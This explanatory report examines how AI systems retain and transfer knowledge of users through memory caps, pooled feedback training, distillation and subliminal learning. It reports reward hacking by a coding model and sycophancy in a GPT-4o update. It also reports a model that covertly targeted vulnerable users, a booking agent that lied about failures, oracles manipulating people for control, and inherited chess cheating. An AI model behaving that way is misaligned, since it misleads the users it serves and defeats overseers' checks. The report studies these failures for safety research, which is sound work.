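A **total cap** limits everything the system carries forward at any time, while a **per-episode cap** limits only what each episode may add. If the system keeps all its earlier notes, a cap of b bits per episode allows up to b × n bits after n episodes. Issa and colleagues prove a similar result for guessing: if two signals each depend separately on a secret, their combined leakage is at most the sum of their individual leakages.

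Suppose each of the 200 engineers runs five episodes a week for 48 weeks, or 240 a year. The table shows the most information about one engineer that the solver's store could hold.

| Rule | After 1 episode | After 20 episodes | After 240 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cap of 8 bits per engineer | 8 bits | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| Cap of 2 bits per episode | 2 bits | 40 bits | 480 bits |
| Both caps | 2 bits | 8 bits | 8 bits |

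The two-bit rule allows enough information to single out one person on Earth by the 17th episode, in the fourth week, although it looks stricter at first. By the end of the year it allows a total of 96,000 bits about the 200 engineers, or 12,000 characters, which is several pages of text. These figures are upper limits, and the store would hold less about an engineer if many of its notes repeated each other or were only about brackets.

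If all the engineers share a single cap of 1,600 bits for the whole solver, the average is eight bits per engineer, but the solver could use all 1,600 on one person. That would hold 200 characters, enough for a couple of detailed sentences. Giving each engineer a separate eight-bit store prevents this, as long as the solver can open only the current user's store.

### Limiting answers and choices

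Designers can also limit the information a system sends out. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) worry that a very capable oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions, could use its answers to manipulate people into giving it more control. Their *low-bandwidth oracle* has to choose each answer from a fixed list that its designers believe contains nothing dangerous. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no".

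A choice from k options conveys at most log₂ k bits. If the solver could answer only by naming one of eight standard brackets, each answer would convey at most three bits.

This limits the oracle's answers but not its knowledge of people. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest using the design for questions whose answers people can judge only subjectively, which works if the oracle has learned enough about people to predict their reactions. A short list does limit how much information returns through users. When an engineer pastes the solver's last answer into a new episode, an answer from a list of eight can bring back at most three bits of what the solver inferred. The limit doesn't cover anything the engineer writes alongside it.

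The difference between a total cap and a per-episode cap matters here too. Suppose designers are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so it takes ten bits to answer. They could ask two oracles for five bits each. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that two messages that are safe separately could be dangerous together, and that both oracles might gain from producing such a pair. The designers can avoid this by checking and rewarding the first oracle's answer before they run the second, but this requires a way to check half an answer.

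The log₂ k limit also applies when people choose among options that an AI system or its developer offers. If the solver proposes eight designs and a reviewer picks one, the choice reveals at most three bits about the reviewer. If the developer tests 16 versions of the solver and releases the one engineers rate highest, the choice transfers at most four bits about the engineers' preferences into the released version. Ten such rounds could transfer up to 40 bits.

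This helps quantify a concern in *Thoughts on Human Models*, that rejecting and repairing flawed systems favors versions whose flaws people miss. Suppose 1 percent of candidate versions have a flaw that makes their answers more appealing to inspectors. Even if the inspectors always prefer a version with the flaw, the winner among 16 candidates has it with a probability of at most 16 percent. In general, choosing among k candidates can multiply the original rate by at most k. After two rounds, the limit is 16 × 16 = 256 times the original rate, which is above 100 percent and so rules nothing out. The calculation assumes that the developer made the candidates without using information about the inspectors.

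### What the count can miss

The proven bound protects people only if S includes everything that passes between episodes. Suppose the solver may keep an eight-bit note in a file, and the computer also records the minute when the solver last changed the file. An eight-hour working day has 480 minutes, so the recorded time can carry 8.9 bits, more than the note.

Issa and colleagues cite an attack that used the timing of keystrokes on an encrypted connection to cut the search for a password by a factor of at least 250, a gain of about eight bits. They also show that releasing data in batches at fixed times can leak less than delaying each item by a random amount. The firm could apply this by having the solver save notes of a fixed length at a fixed hour.

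Reading the notes is not a reliable way to measure how much information they contain. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless-looking outputs can contain measurable information about a secret in the model's context. Counting the possible notes avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to understand them.

A short note can also point to a much larger record. An account name for one of 200 engineers takes only eight bits, but if the software uses it to retrieve the engineer's full history, that history enters the context as new input, which the memory limit doesn't cover. Colaco and Lahjouji call a memory *reversible* if it can recover what it dropped, and they report that reversible memories usually perform better than irreversible ones of the same size. Developers therefore have a good reason to combine a small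 store with a large archive. An effective cap has to include every record the system can look up.

The general knowledge in a model's weights makes a short note more useful. One bit can record that an engineer is new to the job, and the model can then apply what it learned in training about how beginners think and what they tend to accept. The amount a note must hold also depends on how well the model can already guess. If it has a 50 percent chance of guessing an attribute correctly, a single bit can raise that to 100 percent.

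The number of bits in a note does not measure how much harm it can do. One bit can record whether an engineer prefers metric units or whether the engineer has reported a supervisor for misconduct. Both notes satisfy the same cap, so the firm still has to decide which kinds of facts the solver may store.

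## What does a system learn from the pooled data of many users?

Even if every episode starts with an empty context, a developer can train the model on the combined records of all those episodes. This is the cross-user route, and through it the habits of the firm's 200 engineers can influence the answers a newcomer gets.

### From a reaction to a training signal

Most users never grade an answer, so a developer has to turn what they do into training data. Edits are easier to convert than ratings or ordinary behavior. If an engineer changes a 4 mm weld to 6 mm before using the solver's design, the developer gets a pair of answers, one rejected and one preferred.

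*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta logged millions of conversations and trained models to predict the probability that a user would react to a reply in a certain way, such as by giving a thumbs-up or sending another message within ten minutes. To build training data for the next version, the developers had existing models write several replies to the same message and kept the best one if its score was high enough. The main score came from paid annotators' comparisons of replies, and the predicted probabilities of user reactions helped rank the candidates.

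Meta ran an **A/B test** on each version, which gives the new version to some randomly chosen users and the old version to others. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased both how regularly people used the chatbots (by up to 8.8 percent) and how much they used them (by up to 19.4 percent).

### Why pooling favors general knowledge

Pooling can reveal a regularity that is invisible in any one person's data. Suppose engineers give a thumbs-up to 60 percent of answers that contain a neat table of safety factors and to 50 percent of equally good answers without one. If someone rates n answers of each kind, chance typically moves the gap between the two rates by

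√(0.6 × 0.4 / n + 0.5 × 0.5 / n).

If one engineer rates ten answers of each kind, chance moves the gap by 22 percentage points, which is enough to hide the true gap of ten points. Pooling the ratings of all 200 engineers raises n to 2,000 and reduces the effect of chance to 1.6 points. The developer can then be confident that engineers prefer tables, and a model trained on the ratings can learn this preference.

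Models sometimes memorize individual records, but patterns that recur across users have far more influence on the weights, because training adds up small adjustments from a great many conversations. An adjustment that helps with one engineer's habits does little for other engineers. Developers may further reduce the influence of facts about one person by removing identifying details first, as Meta does before annotation and training. The remaining data is largely a record of how people react.

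Meta's scoring models learned some unwanted preferences this way. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and good wishes, so the models learned to favor flattery. Users also tended to reward the concrete answer that followed a clarifying question but not the question itself, so the models favored long answers over questions. Nie and colleagues concluded that the models' scores were unsuitable as a direct reward and used them only to help choose training examples.

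### A new model every five hours

Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, uses its users' reactions as a direct reward in training Composer, the model that writes and edits software for them. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes this use of **reinforcement learning** (RL), in which a model tries things, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. Developers usually train coding models this way in simulated environments. A computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person supervising the model is not, so Cursor also trains on the reactions of real users.

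Each cycle has five steps:

1. The software records how users respond to the current *checkpoint*, a saved version of the weights. One cycle collects billions of tokens.
2. Cursor converts those responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust all the weights and updates them.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests to make sure that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint to users.

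The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day. As a result, the user reactions it trains on are to the current model or a nearly identical one. Training on older reactions could strengthen a habit past the point where it helps.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3 percent. The first two figures measure whether users accepted the work. An edit can stay in the code because it is good or because nobody checked it.

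Composer also learned to get rewards in ways that Cursor had not intended, which researchers call *reward hacking*. To read a file or run a command, Composer has to issue a *tool call* in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn it a bad reward.

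An example with invented rewards shows why breaking a tool call could score higher than attempting the task. Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1, and the model has a 30 percent chance of success on a hard task. If it tries, its expected reward is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If it breaks the tool call, it gets 0, which is better. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures, so in this example a broken call would get −1 and trying would be the better choice.

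Composer then learned a subtler way to avoid bad rewards. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it could not lose points for code it had not written, so it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some of those questions would have been useful, but the reward did not discourage it from continuing to ask. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

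Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users than in a simulation, but also harder to get away with, because people who want working code will object when they don't get it. That is plausible for broken calls and endless questions. The argument is less reassuring if a model learns to describe mediocre code so confidently that users keep it, because this would improve both measures of acceptance without causing a visible fall in editing rates.

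Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. As the pool of users shrinks, the system learns less about people in general and more about those particular users. A solver trained only on the firm's 200 engineers would learn what persuades them, and if it were trained on a team of four, a single reviewer's habits could dominate what it learns.

### Learning from the user's next message

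A reward reduces a user's reaction to a number, but users often explain in words what was wrong. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses these explanations directly, without ratings or a scoring model. The method relies on models often being able to correct an answer after reading the complaint.

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they had asked for YES or NO only. The researchers add the objection to the original prompt, labeled as a future message, and calculate how likely the model would have been to write each token of its old answer if it had seen the objection in advance. The score for token number i is

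A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ],

where π is the probability the model assigns, x is the conversation so far, o is the user's follow-up, y_i is the token and y_<i is the part of the answer before it.

Suppose the objection raises the probability of "YES" from 0.50 to 0.60 and lowers the probability of the comma after it from 0.60 to 0.03. With natural logarithms, "YES" scores +0.18 and the comma scores −3.0. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, so the model learns to stop after "YES".

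On average, this has the same effect as minimizing

L = Σ_i KL( π(· | x, y_<i) ‖ π̄(· | x, o, y_<i) ).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The bar over the second π means that training treats it as a fixed target. Training moves the model's predictions without the follow-up toward its predictions with it. Researchers call training one model to imitate another *distillation*, and this is *self-distillation* because the same model produces both sets of predictions.

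Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the method on WildChat, the collection of real conversations that Pham and colleagues had used to study linkage. They trained one version of Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 14,000 conversations from a curated subset in which users gave some sign of what they thought of the answers, and another version on 14,000 conversations chosen at random. Each set provided about 50,000 examples of a reply and the user's next message.

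| Test | Before training | After curated conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard math and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and the random conversations slightly hurt performance on hard math and coding. A control experiment suggests that the useful information was in the users' reactions. Training a smaller Qwen model to imitate the logged answers, which came from older OpenAI models, lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, while self-distillation on the same conversations raised the original score to 46.1.

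The method ignores much of what users write. When a user asked for an email and then for 27 × 4, the scores were close to zero because the second request revealed nothing about the email. When a user asked for a more formal email, words such as "Hey" and "Just" got strongly negative scores. Over many such requests, a model learns how people like their work emails to sound.

However, one person's taste can be a poor guide to everyone else's. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a model therefore splits each follow-up into parts before training. A part is a *fix* if every fully valid answer to the original request would have to satisfy it, as with correcting a factual error. If only some valid answers would satisfy it, as with a request for an analogy from the kitchen, it is a *refinement*. Fixes change the model's default behavior, while refinements train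 a separate component that decides from the task and the draft answer whether a similar refinement is needed. Training leaves out any part that is unrelated to the original request.

Self-distillation can produce general or particular knowledge, depending on whose messages go into it. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a model on one simulated user who liked short, casual answers. After only 50 interactions, a judge given the user's tastes preferred the new model to the original in more than 85 percent of comparisons. The researchers also prove that, under idealized assumptions, the method maximizes whatever the user privately values. It would therefore favor reassurance for a user who values that over accuracy, and they warn that users' follow-up messages can reward evasive or misleading answers.

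Users can also reward failures they don't recognize. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained small models every night on the attempts that users seemed happy with. In one experiment, simulated customers asked an agent to change bookings or orders but could not see whether it had done so. A separate model read their reactions correctly, yet 80 percent of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The models had at most 1.7 billion weights, and larger ones might cope better with bad training examples. But no model can learn about a flaw from a user's thanks if the user doesn't know about it, as when an engineer doesn't know that a bracket will crack in three years.

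### Sharing lessons without changing the weights

If users share a memory store, one user's experience can affect another's answers even when the developer has frozen the model's weights. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested such a store, made by their own company, in *Learning on the Job*. Every connected agent can use it across sessions, users and models.

The agents worked as customer-service staff for a bank. They had 97 tasks, each with a simulated customer, and about 700 policy documents to search. Each agent attempted every task four times, always in a new conversation. After each episode, the agent learned whether it had succeeded and wrote a rule for the store in the form "when this happens, do that". In one version of the experiment, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

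Mistral Large, a model whose weights are public, succeeded in 6.4 percent of attempts without the store, 10.3 percent with rules based only on success or failure, and 17.0 percent with corrections. With corrections, it solved more of the 97 tasks as the store filled up, from 9 in the first round to 23 in the fourth. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, rose from 24.8 to 39.7 percent with corrections. Each model also did better when it read the store that the other had built.

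The agents received perfectly reliable feedback and got the same tasks four times, so real deployments would probably gain less. The experiment measured how well the agents applied a bank's rules and did not test whether they can store lessons about people's psychology. The format would allow such lessons, though. The agents were told to save "the generalizable pattern" and leave out names and account numbers, and a solver could follow those instructions and write, "When a reviewer hesitates, add a table of safety factors."

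A solver with such a store is not strictly stateless, even if the firm wipes every engineer's context and never retrains the model. A tight memory limit would not necessarily help, because the 1,600-bit store in the earlier example has room for about three sentences of that length, and one is enough to change the answers all 200 engineers get.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished the release on Friday, April 25, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

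The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several rewards OpenAI already used, and it changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Ratings can favor agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the problem worse. OpenAI did not measure how much each change contributed.

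OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

An A/B test of what users like is a poor check on a model trained to please them. If ratings favor flattery, that bias raises both the model's reward in training and its score in the test. Kumar and Garrabrant's inspectors had the same problem with a system that models its judges. Here the model had learned from pooled ratings what ChatGPT's users in general respond to, with no individual inspector involved.

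A scoring model that did not supply the reward can help detect when training has gone too far. One version of Meta's chatbot won 70.7 percent of comparisons with its predecessor when judged by a scoring model trained on user conversations, but only 43.7 percent when judged by one trained on internal conversations. In the A/B test, people given the new version used the chatbot 2.9 percent less. Meta now treats a large gap between the two scores, or an unusually high score, as a sign of this problem.

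### Targeting a few users or lowering the bar for everyone

Before the GPT-4o update, researchers had shown that training on users' ratings could produce worse behavior than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, these users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful things they wanted to do, such as taking drugs. Most gave good ratings to responsible advice, but a minority gave good ratings to encouragement.

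Even when that minority was only 2 percent of users, the model learned to encourage them and behave properly with everyone else. It identified the vulnerable users from descriptions in its context that portrayed them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. This made the problem hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model scored the same as before training.

The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Adding examples of safe behavior had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but sometimes it replaced one problem with another. A booking agent that had learned to lie about failed bookings stopped lying and began talking users out of booking.

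AI systems are rarely given a description of a real user's weaknesses. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (November 2026), Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested what happens when the model can't see what each user wants. They trained an open Qwen model to improve the mood of simulated users, and varied from zero to 50 percent the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave the model 1,000 Reddit posts by people who had asked whether they were in the wrong. The Reddit community had judged half of these people to be at fault.

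Before training, the model told 34 percent of the at-fault authors and 61 percent of the others that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault. Training raised the rate for at-fault authors by three to four percentage points for every ten percentage points of validation-seekers among the training users. With no validation-seekers, the rate did not change.

The model had not become worse at recognizing fault. Zhang and colleagues separated the two possibilities with measures from signal-detection theory:

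d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [ z(H) + z(F) ].

H is the rate at which the model clears authors who are not at fault, F is the rate for those who are, and z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. A higher d′ means the model separates the two groups better, and a lower c means it clears people more readily. For the untrained model, d′ is 0.28 + 0.41 = 0.69 and c is 0.07. When the share of validation-seekers rose from zero to half, d′ rose slightly and c fell by about 0.46, so the model still separated the two groups but cleared people in both more readily.

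Asking the model for honesty did not measurably reduce the increase. The rate rose by 11 points among at-fault authors who asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who didn't ask.

The researchers also trained models that could see what each user wanted. These models did target certain users, as in the 2024 experiment. They cleared at least 96 percent of validation-seekers, whether or not they were at fault, and were stricter than the original model with everyone else. So the same kind of pooled reward can teach a model to exploit a few people or to be too lenient with all of them, depending on whether it can see what each user wants.

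Both experiments used simulated users, and the 2026 one relied mainly on a single small model. Models that other developers trained for empathy and released provide some evidence. Zhang and colleagues could use six of them, and five were more likely than the models they were built from to clear authors who were at fault and had asked for honesty. The empathy-trained models also differed from their originals in other ways, so the mix of users may not be the only cause.

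These results suggest that an empty context is a partial safeguard. A chatbot whose notes record that an engineer hates criticism can use them to target that engineer. A stateless solver has only the current message, which may not reveal the engineer's dislike of criticism. But if enough of its training users rewarded reassurance, it could approve doubtful brackets too readily for all 200 engineers, including those who ask it to be blunt.

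### What user-level differential privacy limits

**Differential privacy** is a mathematical limit on how much one contribution can change the result of a calculation. Applied to training at the level of users, it compares a dataset D with a dataset D′ from which someone has removed everything that one user contributed. A training procedure T is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair, in either order, and every set S of models that training could produce,

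P[T(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[T(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from random noise that the procedure adds during training. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails.

Suppose ε is 0.5, so e^ε is about 1.65. Someone studies a solver trained without a certain engineer's conversations and has a 10 percent chance of concluding that the engineer once hid an error. If the training data had included those conversations, the chance would be at most 16.5 percent plus δ. This holds whatever else the person knows and however they examine the solver.

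The guarantee has to cover users and not just single conversations, because people contribute many, as *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) points out. If ε is 0.1 for one conversation and an engineer has 240 in a year, the value for the engineer can reach 24. Then e^ε is about 26 billion, which limits nothing. The paper compares two ways to protect the whole user:

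- *Group privacy* starts from the guarantee for single records and extends it to all of a user's records. A developer who keeps only ten conversations per engineer gets an ε of 1 in this example, with a somewhat larger δ.
- *User-wise DP-SGD* works during training. At each step, the developer calculates the adjustment to the weights that each sampled user's data would cause, shrinks any that exceed a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total.

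The noise is large enough to hide one person's contribution but too small to hide a pattern that many people share. Suppose 150 of the 200 engineers more readily approve designs that include a table, and the developer wants to publish that count with an ε of 0.5. One person can change the count by at most one, so a standard method adds noise with a typical size of about three. The published figure might be 148 or 152. A reader could still see that about three quarters of the engineers like tables, but couldn't tell how any one of them behaves.

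Language models can learn such regularities under strict privacy limits too. *LMO-DP* (2024) reports an accuracy of over 90 percent with an ε of 0.3 on a standard test of whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative, where earlier private methods scored about 50 percent, no better than guessing. The model learned how people express approval, although the guarantee protects single examples, not users. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends private training to the stage where developers fit a model to people's preferences.

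Differential privacy therefore addresses the concern about privacy much better than the concern about manipulation. It limits what the trained model can reveal about any one engineer, though not what the firm's logs reveal. It is meant to let the model learn what is true of people in general, including what makes them approve a design. A developer could add enough noise to hide that too, but the solver would then also learn little about brackets from its users.

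The same reasoning applies to vulnerable minorities. If 2 percent of a million users share a weakness, that is 20,000 people, and private training can learn the pattern. Two percent of the 200 engineers is only four people. With an ε of 0.5 for each person, the data of all four together can change the probability of any training result by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, which gives them some protection, though it is weak.

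An engineer who joins the firm next year has contributed no data for differential privacy to protect. But the solver may already have learned from the other 200 engineers that a neat table will help it win the newcomer's approval.

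## What passes from one model version to the next?

When a developer replaces a model, knowledge of people can reach the new version through five channels: stored conversations, published transcripts, AI-written text on the web, training on the old model's outputs, and the developer's own decisions. A stored conversation can carry an engineer's name into the new version. A developer's choice between two candidate models can't pass on a name, but it can make the new version better at winning engineers' approval.

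### Stored conversations

The most direct way to pass on knowledge is to train version 2 on conversations with version 1. Meta and Cursor both train new versions on users' reactions to earlier ones and have measured the effects, so there is good evidence that this transfers general knowledge of people.

Knowledge of particular people can also pass, because conversations contain a lot of it. According to *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), Llama 3.3 detected personal information in 34.5 percent of 1,242,109 messages from users' chat histories. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports locations in 12.9 percent of the ChatGPT turns in its dataset and health information in 11.7 percent.

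Models memorize only a little of their training text word for word. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on a million passages of web text, going through them four times. When given the first 50 tokens of each passage, the model reproduced the next 50 exactly for 0.17 percent of the passages, or about 1,700. The largest OLMo 2 model they tested did so for 8.9 percent.

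A model can also keep traces of a record that it can't reproduce. A *membership inference* attack tries to work out from a model's behavior whether a certain record was in its training data. In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) trained three models on 5,500 records written by employees of the software company Databricks. When they compared a training record with one the model wasn't trained on, the best attack on each model scored the training record higher in 93 to 98 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

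These were small, older models trained on few records, and a large model trained on each conversation only once would probably reveal less. Still, the evidence that facts about one person can pass into a later version is strongest for this channel. Whether a company may use a given conversation this way depends on its rules and the user's settings.

### Published transcripts

Published conversations can reach the models of any developer, including companies the user has never dealt with. The best-known collection is WildChat, which Pham and colleagues used to study linkage. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI gathered it by offering two free chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and one on GPT-4, to people who agreed to share their conversations. The first large release had a million conversations. According to *WildChat*, the researchers added each user's state and country and a *hashed*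 IP address, a code that hides the network address. The code groups conversations from the same address, which makes sessions easier to link.

The researchers automatically removed names, email addresses and similar details before publishing the conversations. For *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues ran a commercial detector over a sample of the cleaned conversations. It still found personally identifiable information in more than 70 percent of the queries, and the sample included a real passport number. Such information appeared in 48 percent of translation requests and 16 percent of code-editing requests, probably because people paste in whole documents and files.

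The 70 percent figure overstates how many users revealed personal information about themselves. Most of the detected items were names of people and organizations, and many of the people were characters in stories. The detector also mistook some pieces of code for web addresses. But it missed sensitive topics that involve no name or number. GPT-4 found a topic such as drug use or sexual preferences in almost 15 percent of the conversations. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), researchers told WildChat's makers about the remaining sensitive data, and the makers took steps to remove it. They could not remove it from copies that other people had already downloaded.

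Later models have trained on messages from WildChat users. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, built preference data by pairing each WildChat prompt with a better and a worse answer. According to the counts in *Tulu 3* (2024), the version with 70 billion weights used 110,782 such examples. Feuer and Hegde (2025), in *WildChat-50M*, collected new answers to WildChat users' messages from more than 50 open models and used them to train other models. Preference training changes how a model answers and doesn't train it to produce the prompts, so a name in a prompt matters mainly if an answer repeats it, while what people ask for and how they ask pass to the new model more easily.

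Published conversations can also shape a model that never trains on them. Developers increasingly test assistants with *user models*, language models that play the part of a user. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained user models on different public collections of conversations. Each model kept habits peculiar to its collection, and a classifier identified the collection with accuracy well above chance. Assistants' scores, and the gaps between assistants, also varied substantially with the collection. If a developer picks version 2 by its score with user models trained on WildChat, it may get a version suited to the users of the two free chatbots from which WildChat was collected.

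### AI-written text on the web

An engineer who likes one of the solver's answers may post it on a technical forum, and another AI developer may later collect the post for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. The post could pass on particular knowledge if it repeats the engineer's problem. More often it would pass on the answer's style, including habits that earlier users rewarded.

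People don't post a random sample of the answers they get from AI systems. Suh and Chang note that collections of publicly shared chats may favor particular users and conversations. If engineers mostly post answers that impressed them, a later model trained on those posts learns what impresses engineers, even though nobody collected ratings.

This mechanism is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. None of the studies here traces a habit from one model's users through the open web into another model. One firm's posts would also be a tiny part of a pretraining dataset, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could have a much larger effect.

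### What a student inherits from its teacher's data

Distillation can also take place between two models, a *teacher* and a *student* that imitates it. The student can train on text the teacher wrote, often called synthetic data, or learn to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. With either method, a developer might give version 2 the skills of version 1 without using the old conversations.

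Some developers have treated distillation as a way to protect privacy, since the student model is never trained on the teacher's private data. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training the teacher on one half of the Databricks records and the student on the other. They then attacked the student to find out which records the teacher had trained on. Given pairs of one record the teacher had trained on and one it had not, the strongest attacks gave the teacher's record the higher score in 64 to 83 percent of pairs across six distillation methods. The students could also reproduce 11.35 percent of the samples that the teachers had memorized.

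Borkar and colleagues got a more reassuring result. Their teacher could recite 1,955 passages that an ordinary model of the student's size could not, and the student could recite only 18 of these, or 0.9 percent. The student had trained on the same passages as the teacher, so some of the 18 may not have come through the teacher. The ordinary model could also recite nearly all of the other passages the student recited, which suggests that some text is easy to memorize or complete. Such text may make up part of the 11.35 percent in the Databricks experiment.

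In distillation, a student model trained on the teacher's written text inherited 2.7 times as many of the teacher's own memorized passages as one trained to match the teacher's probabilities. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) tested synthetic text with *canaries*, artificial records that researchers plant in training data and look for later. Very unusual canaries were easy to detect in the model but less likely to leave traces in the text it wrote. An engineer's odd phrase could therefore stay in version 1's weights without reaching version 2, even if a more ordinary remark does.

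A teacher can also pass on records that it never trained on. In some forms of distillation, the developer puts extra information in the teacher's context to help it guide the student. Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaky Students* that the student's outputs can then reveal which records the teacher received. If version 1 read the engineers' files while it trained version 2, wiping version 1's context afterward would not remove what version 2 had learned from them.

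### Subliminal learning

A student can pick up traits that don't appear in the teacher's text at all. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect, **subliminal learning**, in 2025. A typical experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher to love owls.
2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers, such as "192, 437, 362".
3. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers.
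4. They train a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher.
5. They ask the student to name its favorite animal.

The student often names the owl, but how often depends heavily on how researchers train it. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favored cats. A student named the cat 87 percent of the time when they trained only a low-rank adapter, a very small set of added weights, and 3 percent of the time when they adjusted all the weights.

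Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes only from such adapters (LoRA is the usual kind). Later work contradicts this. Feng and colleagues found that adjusting all the weights can also produce the effect but takes far more data, and a team working with a smaller model got it without adapters too. Nief and colleagues' other finding, that the effect is fragile, has held up better. In one of their tests, a student named the wolf 50 percent of the time when its instructions matched those used in training, and 13 percent when it had no instructions.

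A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose the teacher and the student begin with the same weights, and learning to love owls shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For an input x, the teacher's output then changes by about J_x Δ, where J_x is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to match that output, its weights shift by

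δ = η J_xᵀ J_x Δ,

where η is a small positive number and J_xᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. The overlap between the two shifts is

Δ · δ = η ‖J_x Δ‖²,

which is a square times a positive number and so can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, therefore moves the student in the teacher's direction or leaves it where it was. If the two models start from different weights, they have different tables, and the guarantee disappears.

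Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different base models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this more finely by changing the starting weights of small Pythia models, the order of their pretraining data, or both. In the table, a run succeeds if the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison student did.

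| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in the student's preference in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer through the teacher's text therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but it is far stronger and more reliable with one. A shared base model mattered less when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. A developer that builds version 2 from the same base model as version 1 creates the conditions in which transfer through text is strongest.

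Subliminal learning can also pass on more complex traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated requests. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 percent. A student gained essentially nothing from text by a teacher that had the same skill but a different base model. In another experiment, a teacher that tended to cheat at chess wrote lists of numbers. A student trained on those lists tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, up from 10.9 percent.

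These experiments did not test whether a teacher model's knowledge of its users passes to the student this way. The researchers installed a preference, a skill or a rule in the teacher and looked for it in the student.

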